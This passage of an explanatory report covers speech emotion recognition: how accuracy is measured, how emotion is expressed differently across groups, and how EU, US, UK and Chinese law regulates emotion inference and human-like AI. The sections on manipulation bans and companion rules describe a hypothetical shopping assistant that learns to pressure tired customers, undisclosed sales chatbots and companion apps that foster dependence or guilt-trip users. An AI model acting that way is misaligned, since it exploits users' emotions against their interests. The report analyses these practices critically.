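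Researchers therefore often use unweighted average recall. For each emotion, they calculate the share of clips that the software labels correctly, then they average those shares. The software in this example gets 100% for neutral clips and 0% for angry ones, so its average is 50%, no better than guessing. Another common measure, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion (F1 is the combination of precision and recall used above for the laughing robot).

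Systems that rate arousal or valence need a different measure, the concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the correlation between the software's ratings and the human ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. A concordance of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. Suppose the software's ratings are always exactly two points higher than the human ratings, and both sets have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 1, but the concordance is only 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

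Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* that the winner of the competition's rating task scored 0.68 for arousal, 0.64 for valence and 0.50 for dominance. In their own earlier tests, adding transcripts had improved scores for valence more than for arousal or dominance.

The gap between acted and natural speech appears even with a single model, though comparing different systems on different recordings could exaggerate it. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, on each of their collections. Its macro-F1 averaged 66.0 out of 100 on acted speech and 40.1 on natural speech.

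### What audio language models add

General audio models can label emotions without special training. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 with two prompts. Some clips were scripted sentences whose words already expressed an emotion, and others were dialogue from the television comedy *Friends*.

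| Correct labels | Transcript only | Transcript and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted emotional sentences | 81–85% | 87–91% |
| Dialogue from *Friends* | 60–61% | 54–58% |

The wording of the scripted sentences revealed the emotion, so the model did well even without sound. With *Friends*, adding the actors' voices made its answers slightly worse. The best score of 91% is therefore poor evidence that the model can detect emotion from tone.

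Jing and Laban also estimated how much the emotion in each speaker's words differed from the emotion in their tone. When the model received audio, a mismatch one standard deviation larger raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25%, depending on the collection. On the scripted sentences, simpler classifiers that received only numerical estimates of the emotion in words and tone did better when the two disagreed. The mismatch therefore seems to contain useful information that the audio model did not use.

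This weakness appears where hearing emotion should be most useful, as when someone says "I'm fine" but is close to tears. However, the researchers ran these tests in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-Live, and newer voice models may do better. The clips were also isolated remarks, whereas an assistant can use the rest of the conversation.

### Differences between speakers

Emotion software may work better for some people than for others, but comparisons can be misleading because the size and type of a collection of recordings can affect scores more than its language does. After training, Qwen2-Audio scored 84 on an Amharic collection, 65 on a French one and 40 on a Greek one. An older system scored 84 on the Greek collection, which has only 604 recordings, so the low score does not show that Greek speakers are hard to understand. Two English collections produced scores of 99.9 and 11.1,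 a wider gap than the one between Amharic and Greek.

There is better evidence that culture affects how people express and recognise emotions. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues cite a dozen studies in which listeners recognised vocal emotions better when the speaker was from their own group. They also describe an analysis of more than 3,000 minutes of emotional speech from around the world, which found that a speaker's country and language substantially affected how an intended emotion sounded. Software trained mainly on one group's speech may therefore misread speakers from other groups.

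A similar pattern appears with faces. Barrett discusses a 2002 meta-analysis in which people in Western countries chose the expected answer about 85% of the time, compared with 72% in cultures less similar to the United States. But 95% of its studies gave people a list of answers to choose from, so both figures probably overstate how well people recognise expressions without one.

Health and age can also change how a voice sounds. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues cite evidence that autism, depression and Parkinson's disease can affect how people use or understand emotional prosody, and that using it effectively becomes harder with age. Software might label a cheerful person with Parkinson's disease as sad because their voice is quiet and flat.

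There is less evidence on accent and gender. Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained one model to identify speakers' gender as well as rate their emotions, which raised its average concordance only from 0.659 to 0.661. This doesn't show whether the model made more mistakes about men or women. Zhang and colleagues report results by collection, not by speakers' accent, gender or age. The winners of the podcast competition report overall scores, which could be high even if a system works badly for speakers of a particular accent, gender or age.

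Developers can check for this by comparing error rates between groups. If software wrongly labels 10% of all calm callers as angry, but 25% of those with a particular accent, the overall figure hides a serious problem. Developers need enough calls from each group, and labels from listeners who know how that group normally speaks. Otherwise the test labels may contain the same prejudice that the software learnt in training.

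### Comparing software with what speakers felt

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested software against people's reports of their own emotions. They trained models on listeners' ratings of podcasts, then applied them to 273 monologues from the MuSE collection. The speakers had talked for about two minutes at a time and then rated their own arousal and valence.

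In this study, the model that analysed sound agreed moderately with listeners about how aroused, or worked up, the speakers seemed (a concordance of 0.48), but hardly at all with the speakers' own ratings of how aroused they felt (0.03). For valence, meaning how positive or negative the emotion was, the concordance was 0.42 with listeners' ratings and 0.26 with speakers' own.

The people who listened to the monologues did no better. The concordance between their ratings and the speakers' own was −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence. Software that learns from listeners will probably miss the same feelings they do. Part of the problem may be that each speaker gave a single rating for two minutes of speech, during which their feelings could have changed.

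Agreement was much better in a second collection, IEMOCAP, where the sound model reached 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence. But the speakers were acting, and they rated their emotions later while watching recordings of themselves, so they were partly judging their emotions as an observer would.

In El-Tawil and colleagues' study, estimates of valence matched speakers' own ratings more closely when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model rated the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. For the most significant monologues, its valence estimates had a concordance of 0.8 with the speakers' ratings, compared with close to zero for the least significant.

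That result is impressive, but the language model was given only transcripts, not audio. It also rated both how significant each monologue was and how the speaker felt, so it may have picked out people who described their feelings clearly. Even if an assistant can tell that someone is miserable from a two-minute description of their divorce, it may not be able to tell from their tone of voice when they ask about the weather.

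### Why most flagged callers may not be angry

An anger detector can classify most callers correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 callers are angry, and its detector flags 80% of the angry callers and 10% of the others. It would flag 40 callers who are angry and 95 who are not.

Of the 50 angry callers, the detector flags 40. Of the 950 others, it flags 95. So it flags 135 people, of whom only 40, or about 30%, are angry. The general formula is:

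share of flagged callers who are angry = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of callers who are angry, d is the share of angry callers the detector flags, and f is the share of other callers it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results on different phone lines.

| Callers who are angry | Flagged callers who are angry |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
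| 50% | 89% |

The last row shows why a balanced test can mislead a buyer. The podcast competition used 400 test clips for each emotion, so fear made up 12.5% of the test clips, compared with about 1% of the training clips. A detector that does well on equal numbers of angry and calm callers may still give mostly false warnings on an ordinary day, when few callers are angry.

Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. The detector in the example classifies 89.5% of callers correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly.

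A company could wait for two flags before acting. If the detector's mistakes were independent, it would flag 32 angry callers and about ten others twice, so 77% of those flagged twice would be angry. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a caller with a naturally loud voice or a crying baby in the background might get flagged every time.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the assistant does with a flag. If it only speaks more plainly and offers a human adviser, the 95 mistaken flags do little harm, and some of those callers may be glad of the offer. If it adds "aggressive" to flagged callers' customer records, most of those notes will be wrong. If the detector was trained on listeners' labels, even its correct flags show only that callers sounded angry.

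### How to validate a detector of felt emotion

Nobody can observe a feeling directly, so a good test would combine several imperfect measures. Researchers could recruit people who already use a voice assistant and ask them, at random moments just after they speak to it, how pleasant and how activated they feel. Lee, Chaspari and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Engineering View on Emotions and Speech* that asking people during their everyday lives reduces memory errors.

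People may still misjudge their feelings or prefer not to admit them. The researchers should therefore also cause some of the emotions. The assistant could fail on purpose for a random half of the participants, much as Klein and colleagues made their web game freeze. If the failures made people report more frustration but the software's estimates stayed the same, the software would be missing a real change. If its estimates rose too, that would be better evidence that it detects frustration than agreement with either listeners or self-reports alone.

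To show that it can tell what a speaker feels from their voice, software would have to work on people whose voices it had never encountered and do better than a text model given only the transcript. If it didn't beat the text model, it might be detecting emotion from the words alone. It should also recognise changes within the same person, because software could score well by telling cheerful people from gloomy ones while failing to detect when a cheerful person is upset.

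Finally, the researchers should include each emotion as often as it occurs in ordinary use, include people who are trying to hide their feelings, and report errors separately by language, accent, gender, age and relevant health conditions. A system that passed in a bank's call centre would need another test before anyone used it on patients or drivers, because people express themselves differently in those settings.

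### When perceived emotion is enough

Many uses don't require knowing what the speaker feels. A developer who wants a synthetic voice to sound sympathetic needs to know how listeners perceive it, and the software has no feelings to measure. Giordano and colleagues suggest that an archive of performances may need labels for what the speakers intended to express, while a search or accessibility tool may need labels for what listeners are likely to perceive. For example, a deaf viewer can learn from the caption "angrily" how a line sounds to hearing viewers, even if the actor wasn't angry.

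Perceived emotion may also be enough if an assistant only asks a question in response. For example, it could ask a user with a shaky voice whether they have already taken the ibuprofen, and a user who is just cold could say no.

Perceived emotion isn't enough when a decision depends on what someone really feels or will do. In NYU Steinhardt's interview, Kang says companies have proposed voice analysis for mental health screening, recruitment and predicting loan defaults. A depressed person may sound cheerful to a stranger, and a nervous applicant may be excellent at the job. For these uses, developers should compare the software's results with clinical assessments, job performance or loan repayments, not with a panel's opinion of how people sound.

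Call centres are a harder case. According to Kang, some use speech emotion recognition to judge whether operators sound pleasant enough, and pay bonuses to those who do. The employer could argue that it wants to measure perceived emotion, since customers can't hear what an operator privately feels. But the software's standard for a pleasant voice comes from particular actors and the people who designed the data, not from the company's customers. An operator with a flat voice could therefore satisfy every caller and still not get the bonus.

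## European Union rules on inferring emotion

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans AI that infers workers' emotions from their voices. An employer that paid call-centre staff bonuses based on software's ratings of how pleasant they sounded would probably be breaking the law. Companies may still analyse customers' voices on the same calls if they tell the customers, though stricter requirements will apply from December 2027.

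### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* breaks this definition into its elements and finds it ambiguous.

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their voice or the way they walk or type. EU data protection law covers only biometric data that allow or confirm a person's identification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that the AI Act has no such condition. Software can therefore fall under the Act even if it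 isn't used to identify the speaker.

Under the Act, an emotion recognition system is one that infers emotion from biometric data, which doesn't include written text. The term therefore covers software that infers anger from how someone types, but not software that infers it from the words "I'm furious" in an email.

The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so a company can't avoid the rules by claiming that its software detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, because they are physical states. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, a whisper or a raised voice, doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, for example that a caller who has raised their voice is angry.

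An employer might argue that its software measures only how pleasant an operator sounds, not what the operator feels. The Commission's position on attitudes suggests that this argument would fail. But the Commission's examples of permitted software include a system that counts how often a broadcaster's newsreaders smile, and scoring pleasantness has something in common with both inferring an attitude and counting smiles.

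### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, including "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues found the same three problems in research on facial expressions. The recital also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which makes it hard for workers to refuse.

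The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "workplace" to include job applicants, volunteers and self-employed people. An employer can't analyse emotions in job interviews or monitor the emotional tone of video meetings, even to prevent conflict. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that analyses their emotions, but a school can't require its students to use one.

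The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. "Medical" covers certified medical devices used for treatment, and help for employees with autism, but not general well-being. An employer therefore can't use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. A company could monitor the stress of workers who handle dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use the results to assess their performance.

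Unlike the definition in Article 3(39), the ban mentions neither biometric data nor intentions. The Commission argues that both should apply to the ban, for consistency. But its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the court decided that the ban doesn't depend on biometric data, an employer that searched its employees' emails for signs of anger might also be breaking it.

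Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the Act's bans narrowly.

### High-risk systems and the duty to inform

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is generally classed as high-risk, so it has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A provider can exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not one that profiles people. Estimating a caller's emotions probably counts as profiling, because it assesses a personal characteristic.

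The accuracy requirement may be less protective than it sounds, because software can match listeners' labels without detecting what anybody feels.

Article 50(3) requires the organisation that uses an emotion recognition system, which the Act calls the deployer, to inform the people exposed to it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), deployers must inform everyone exposed, including children, no later than their first exposure. They can do so in speech, in writing or with standard icons. The duty also applies if the system analyses recordings afterwards.

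A phone message that says only "this call may be recorded for quality purposes" seems insufficient, because it doesn't mention emotion recognition. But Article 50(3) doesn't require the company to explain why it analyses emotions, and it doesn't give the caller a right to refuse. It also exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

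### What applies now

The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and other systems on the same list, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Even then, a provider that has already put a type and model of system on the market can generally keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, although those that often redesign their voice models may not benefit for long.

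The duty to inform people about emotion recognition, in Article 50(3), started on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation gave some providers of generative AI four more months to mark their output as artificial, but it didn't postpone this duty. For 16 months, companies therefore have to tell people about emotion recognition without having to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

The European Commission (2026) approved the text of its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026 and said it would formally adopt them once all the translations were ready. It may not have done so yet. In May, the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy expected a final version by the end of 2026, so the examples in the draft could still change.

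### One call centre under the rules

Suppose a bank buys software that estimates emotions, to use on its call centre agents, on customers who phone and on customers who type in a chat window.

| What the software analyses | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Agents' voices, to monitor or assess them | Banned since February 2025 |
| Agents' voices, only for their own training | Allowed under strict conditions |
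| Customers' voices | Allowed if the bank informs them; high-risk requirements from December 2027 |
| The words customers type | Outside the rules on emotion recognition |
| How customers type | Treated like their voices |

Monitoring call-centre agents' emotions is the clearest case of a banned use. The German regulator's page on the bans, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, gives call centres that track their employees' anger as an example of an illegal practice. The Commission allows emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, provided that the results don't reach human resources or affect the agent's assessment or promotion. An agent might reasonably doubt that a manager who can see the results will disregard them when deciding on a promotion.

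Under the draft guidelines, software that estimates a customer's satisfaction from the tone, pitch and volume of their voice is high-risk, even if the company only wants statistics or wants to transfer angry callers to a human. This applies even if the software doesn't identify the caller.

Both people speak on the same call, so the bank would need to keep the agent's voice out of the analysis, for example by recording the two sides separately. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also stresses the need for safeguards that prevent software from detecting workers' emotional states.

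Even with separate recordings, the bank could use its customers' emotions to judge its agents. If one agent's callers often end up angry, a manager might cut that agent's bonus. The software wouldn't have inferred the agent's emotions, so the ban apparently wouldn't apply, although the Act has a separate high-risk category for systems that manage workers. The agent could lose money because the software misread a customer, or because they got more calls about missing payments than their colleagues.

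The bank could also transcribe its agents' calls and look for signs of emotion in the words alone. This would probably fall outside the ban as the Commission interprets it, because a plain transcript contains no tone, although the Commission's examples concern written text rather than transcripts of speech. Yet analysing the words might reveal more about an agent's feelings than analysing tone, as transcripts did for some of the speakers in El-Tawil and colleagues' study.

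### Is a voice assistant an emotion recognition system?

General voice assistants are harder to classify because people use them for many purposes. DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission bases the classification on the purpose the provider intends. Under the Act, the provider's advertising is part of the evidence for that purpose.

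An assistant that its maker advertises as able to notice when people are upset is probably an emotion recognition system, but one that whispers back when its user whispers probably isn't, because it responds to an obvious feature of the voice.

The law is less clear about a speech-to-speech model, which can respond to tone without labelling the emotion. Its developer could argue that the model turns one sound into another and infers nothing about emotion. A regulator could reply that the developer trained it to respond to fear, and that the definition doesn't require a label. The regulator's argument seems stronger for "affective dialog", which Google advertises as responding to a user's expression, than for GPT-Live, which OpenAI describes as adapting to pauses, interruptions and pace. So two models that behave similarly could differ in legal status because their makers describe them differently.

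The Commission hasn't settled the question. Its draft says that AI companions aren't specifically classed as high-risk, but some might be if they are intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls. It also classes a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk, even if nobody else sees the results. An assistant therefore wouldn't be exempt from the rules just because it shared its estimates only with the user.

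Whether affective dialog counts as emotion recognition matters most at work. If it does, a company that gives its staff an assistant with this feature might be breaking the ban, even if no manager learns how anyone sounded. The Commission's closest example is an employer that uses digital assistants to measure employees' anxiety or boredom. An assistant that only speaks more gently to someone who sounds worried is quite different, and a court might well treat it differently, particularly if it agrees with the Commission that the bans are narrow.

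### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

The ban on inferring emotions doesn't prevent a shop from using a customer's voice to decide when to press for a sale. Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation, might do so. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission sets out four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
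2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

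The shopping assistant that learns to press harder when customers sound tired could meet the second condition even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the rewards it receives. The ban could apply even if customers notice the pressure, because it also covers influence that people recognise but can't resist. The provider could defend itself by showing that the behaviour was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions.

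The third condition is harder to prove. A shop's records might show that sales to tired customers rose when the assistant pressed them harder. That would be good evidence that the assistant changed some decisions, but not that it impaired anyone's ability to make an informed one. A regulator would probably also want recordings of the calls or the instructions and rewards the company used.

The harm must also be significant. Paying £10 too much for a kettle is unlikely to qualify, but taking out an unaffordable loan might. The Act also mentions harm to groups, but it isn't obvious that a small loss to each of a million customers would count. A company could therefore make a lot of money from a tactic that does too little harm to each person to break this ban.

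Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it does require distorted behaviour and significant harm. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Being tired, frightened or recently heartbroken isn't on that list. An assistant that exploits a customer's loneliness might therefore break this rule if the customer is 80 but might be legal if the customer is 40.

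The clearest violations are frauds, such as the chatbot in one of the Commission's examples, which uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative in a scam. The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices may be more useful for the overpriced kettle, because it covers misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm.

### A Hungarian bank and data protection law

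The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can make emotion analysis illegal even where the AI Act allows it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. A company needs a legal basis for processing a recording of someone's voice, and must tell that person what it does with the recording and why.

In February 2022, more than two years before the AI Act entered into force, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints (about €700,000 at the time) for analysing customers' emotions. The bank ran recordings of customer-service calls through AI software that searched for keywords and signs of the callers' emotional state. The software then ranked the calls to help staff decide whom to ring back first. The bank wanted to prevent complaints and keep customers from leaving.

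Instead of asking for consent, the bank relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own interests against the rights of the people affected. The authority decided that the bank hadn't done this properly, hadn't clearly told customers about the voice analysis and hadn't given them an effective way to object. The bank's own assessment had identified the processing as high-risk, but it had done too little to reduce the risk. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in this way.

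If the bank used the same software today, the AI Act wouldn't ban it. The bank could comply with Article 50(3) by telling callers that it uses emotion recognition, but it would still need a valid legal basis, an explanation of its purpose and a way for callers to object. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission also stresses that informing people doesn't make emotion recognition lawful.

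The case also shows the limits of relying on data protection law. The authority objected to how this bank handled its customers' data, so another bank might be able to justify similar software by asking for consent and explaining it clearly, which would be harder to do under a ban.

### Is the ban too narrow or too broad?

Critics can use the ban's own justification to argue that it is too narrow. If software can't reliably tell whether an employee is angry, it presumably can't tell whether a customer is either. The Act singles out workers and students because they have less power to refuse. But that doesn't explain why the draft guidelines class police body cameras that detect aggressive behaviour as high-risk instead of banned. Someone facing a police officer usually has even less power to refuse than an employee, and a mistake could lead to an arrest.

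The exclusion of written text is also hard to justify from an employee's point of view. An employee who wants to keep their distress private has much the same reason to object whether software detects it in their voice or in their messages. One practical reason for the distinction is that people can choose their words more easily than they can control a tremble in their voice. But staff who answer customers in writing all day can't avoid producing text, and they may not know that software is analysing it.

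Others can argue that the ban is too broad because it has no exception for consent. An employee who wants an assistant to warn them about signs of burnout can't get one from their employer, even if nobody else sees the results. This protects colleagues who would feel pressure to agree, but it also takes the choice away from people who would benefit. A better rule might allow tools that work, that employees choose for themselves, and whose results the employer can't see.

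Outside the workplace, the dispute is about the high-risk category. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the smartwatch example is likely to cause debate in the wearables industry. A watch that wrongly tells its owner they seem bored does little harm, yet the draft puts it in the same category as the police cameras.

Broad rules could also discourage useful responses to tone, such as asking a frightened user whether they have already taken ibuprofen. If responding to tone made a voice assistant high-risk, its developer might make it ignore tone or use a model that never produces an explicit estimate of emotion. The second option would be worse for regulators because it would leave them no recorded estimate, such as "afraid", to check.

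These objections concern different uses, so both can be right. Software that affects a person's job, loan or freedom deserves stricter rules than software that only prompts a question. The Act partly reflects this by singling out work and education, but its definition of emotion recognition does not depend on how a company uses the result.

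## Rules elsewhere and rules for human-sounding voices

Outside the EU, few laws deal with emotion recognition directly. Illinois regulates voice data that could identify a speaker, and the UK relies on general data protection law. The US communications regulator requires consent for calls that use AI voices, while California and New York require companion chatbots to tell users they aren't human. China has gone furthest, regulating the emotional relationship between a user and an AI.

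Some of these rules affect how a system sounds, and others affect what it infers about the user.

| Rule | Expressive output | Emotion inference |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric privacy law (2008) | Not directly | Only if the voice data could identify the speaker |
| UK regulator's warning (2022) | No | Yes, through data protection law |
| US ruling on AI voices in calls (2024) | Any AI voice, expressive or flat | No |
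| New York companion law (in force November 2025) | Notice that the companion isn't human | Mentioned but not restricted |
| California companion law (in force January 2026) | Notice if users could be misled | Not restricted |
| China's measures (in force July 2026) | Restricted if it fosters dependence or manipulates users | Not restricted, and partly necessary to comply |

### Voiceprints in Illinois

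The best-known US law on voice data is Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). Before a company collects someone's voiceprint, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are greater.

Since August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's voiceprint in the same way owes that person damages for only one collection. A call centre that negligently took voiceprints from 10,000 callers could still owe $10 million.

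The Act doesn't define a voiceprint or mention emotion, so software that scores calls for anger but can't tell one caller from another seems to fall outside it. However, recent cases suggest the Act may cover more voice software than companies expected.

In June 2026 a federal judge let a case against Meta continue, as Dinzeo (2026) reports in *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*. Meta argued that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify the plaintiff. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, the judge held that the Act applies if Meta could have identified the plaintiff from her voice data, whether or not it did. The judge declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, and she hasn't found Meta liable.

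An Illinois court has also allowed Siri users to sue Apple as a group. Siri turns everything its users say into "feature vectors", sets of numbers that describe the sound. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) notes that these numbers can be used to identify a speaker.

Emotion detectors also turn voices into numbers. If those numbers could identify a caller, a company might need written consent even if it only wanted to know who sounded angry. But if the company made the numbers useless for identification, it could probably keep scoring callers' emotions without consent.

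The Act also has large gaps. Employers can make consent a condition of employment, whereas the AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work even if employees agree. The Act exempts many financial institutions, as well as information captured from patients in a health care setting. In 2026 a federal appeals court extended the financial exemption to voice authentication that the software company Nuance provides for such institutions, according to Nuance's law firm in the case, Jenner & Block. The Act may therefore not protect someone who phones a bank about a missing payment.

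Texas and Washington have biometric laws that cover voiceprints too, but only the state's attorney general can sue under them.

The Illinois law could also affect how companies make synthetic voices. Journalists and audiobook narrators have sued Google, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs and others for allegedly building voice systems from people's voiceprints without consent. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists Gemini Live among the products involved. If the plaintiffs win, developers may have to get permission from the people whose voices they use, but could still make the synthetic voice as warm as they like.

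### The UK's warning

In October 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations about the risks of emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The ICO was particularly concerned about discrimination, and said it hadn't seen any emotion analysis technology that complied with data protection law.

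Despite the warning, companies in the UK can analyse callers' emotions, but they need a legal basis and must treat callers fairly, much as under the EU law that Hungary's regulator applied to a bank. UK law gives biometric data special protection only when a company uses it to identify someone, so the voice data an anger detector analyses may not qualify.

The ICO followed the warning in 2024 with guidance on using biometric data to recognise people, not their emotions. In a strategy published in June 2025, it promised to set a high bar for AI that infers emotions from people's bodies or behaviour. A British employer could therefore still try to justify software that the EU bans, although that would be difficult if the software doesn't work reliably.

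### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

In January 2024, a fake recording of President Biden's voice told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Companies generally need a person's consent before calling them with such a voice, and the caller must identify the business responsible for the call.

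The FCC's ruling applies equally to flat and expressive voices. It doesn't require callers to disclose that they are AI, which the FCC proposed separately later that year. It also doesn't cover people who phone a company and reach an expressive assistant, because the 1991 law regulates the calls that companies make. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of that law, so a court could disagree with the ruling.

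New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It applies to systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and discussing personal matters. The companion must tell users, aloud or in writing, that they aren't communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

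The law's definition of an AI companion mentions algorithms that recognise emotion, including from a voice, but the law doesn't limit what companies may infer. It does require them to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and also requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

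California's law exempts smart speakers that act as voice assistants, but only if they don't sustain a relationship with the user or produce responses likely to cause an emotional reaction. An assistant that sets timers in a flat voice should qualify, but an expressive voice, such as one that sighs in sympathy, could help bring a smart speaker under the law.

### Does AI disclosure make a voice less influential?

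Telling people that they are talking to an AI can have a large effect if they would otherwise think it was human. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues had chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by nearly 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curter and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

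This is much stronger evidence than Fan and Liu's experiment because the customers were making real purchases. Fan and Liu's participants only reported being less willing to follow a voice's advice when they believed the voice was artificial. But people who hang up on a chatbot may also miss an offer that would have suited them. The experiment with real purchases shows that AI disclosure reduces sales, but it doesn't show that disclosure helps people tell good offers from bad ones.

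Disclosure seems to matter less when people are judging an argument. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans written messages about public policy. Labeling the messages as AI-written didn't significantly change how persuasive they were, even though most people believed the label.

The two results are compatible. A salesperson depends partly on the customer's willingness to keep talking, and people may feel less obliged to be polite to a machine. A written argument gives the same reasons whoever wrote it. The effect of disclosing that a voice is artificial may therefore depend on whether it persuades mainly by its manner or by its arguments. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying both how expressive a voice is and whether people know it is artificial.

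Disclosure adds even less for people who open ChatGPT, because they already know it is an AI. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary on China's rules, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect emotional dependence to be much less likely when users clearly know they are talking to a machine, but they cite no evidence for this. The users who mourned changes to Replika presumably knew it was a chatbot.

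Reminders based on time will also not reach most users. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people with the engaging voice used it for about six minutes a day on average, and someone could keep that up for years without hearing a three-hour reminder.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China regulates the relationship more directly. The *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) took effect on 15 July. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction through text, images, speech or video.

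The December 2025 draft didn't require the emotional interaction to be continuing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the draft covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version is narrower. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and education unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. An AI homework tutor that a child confides in every evening might lose its exemption.

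The measures contain several rules on dependence:

- Providers may not excessively indulge users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships.
- They may not make it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction.
- They must warn users who show signs of excessive dependence that the conversation is AI-generated.
- They must remind everyone to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use.
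- They must let users leave easily, including by voice, and may not keep the conversation going to stop them.

The last rule seems to prohibit some of the guilt-inducing goodbyes that researchers found in companion apps. The first rule is harder to apply. If a regulator had to prove that an app damaged someone's relationships, it would need to show that the person stopped seeing their friends because of the app and not because of a falling-out.

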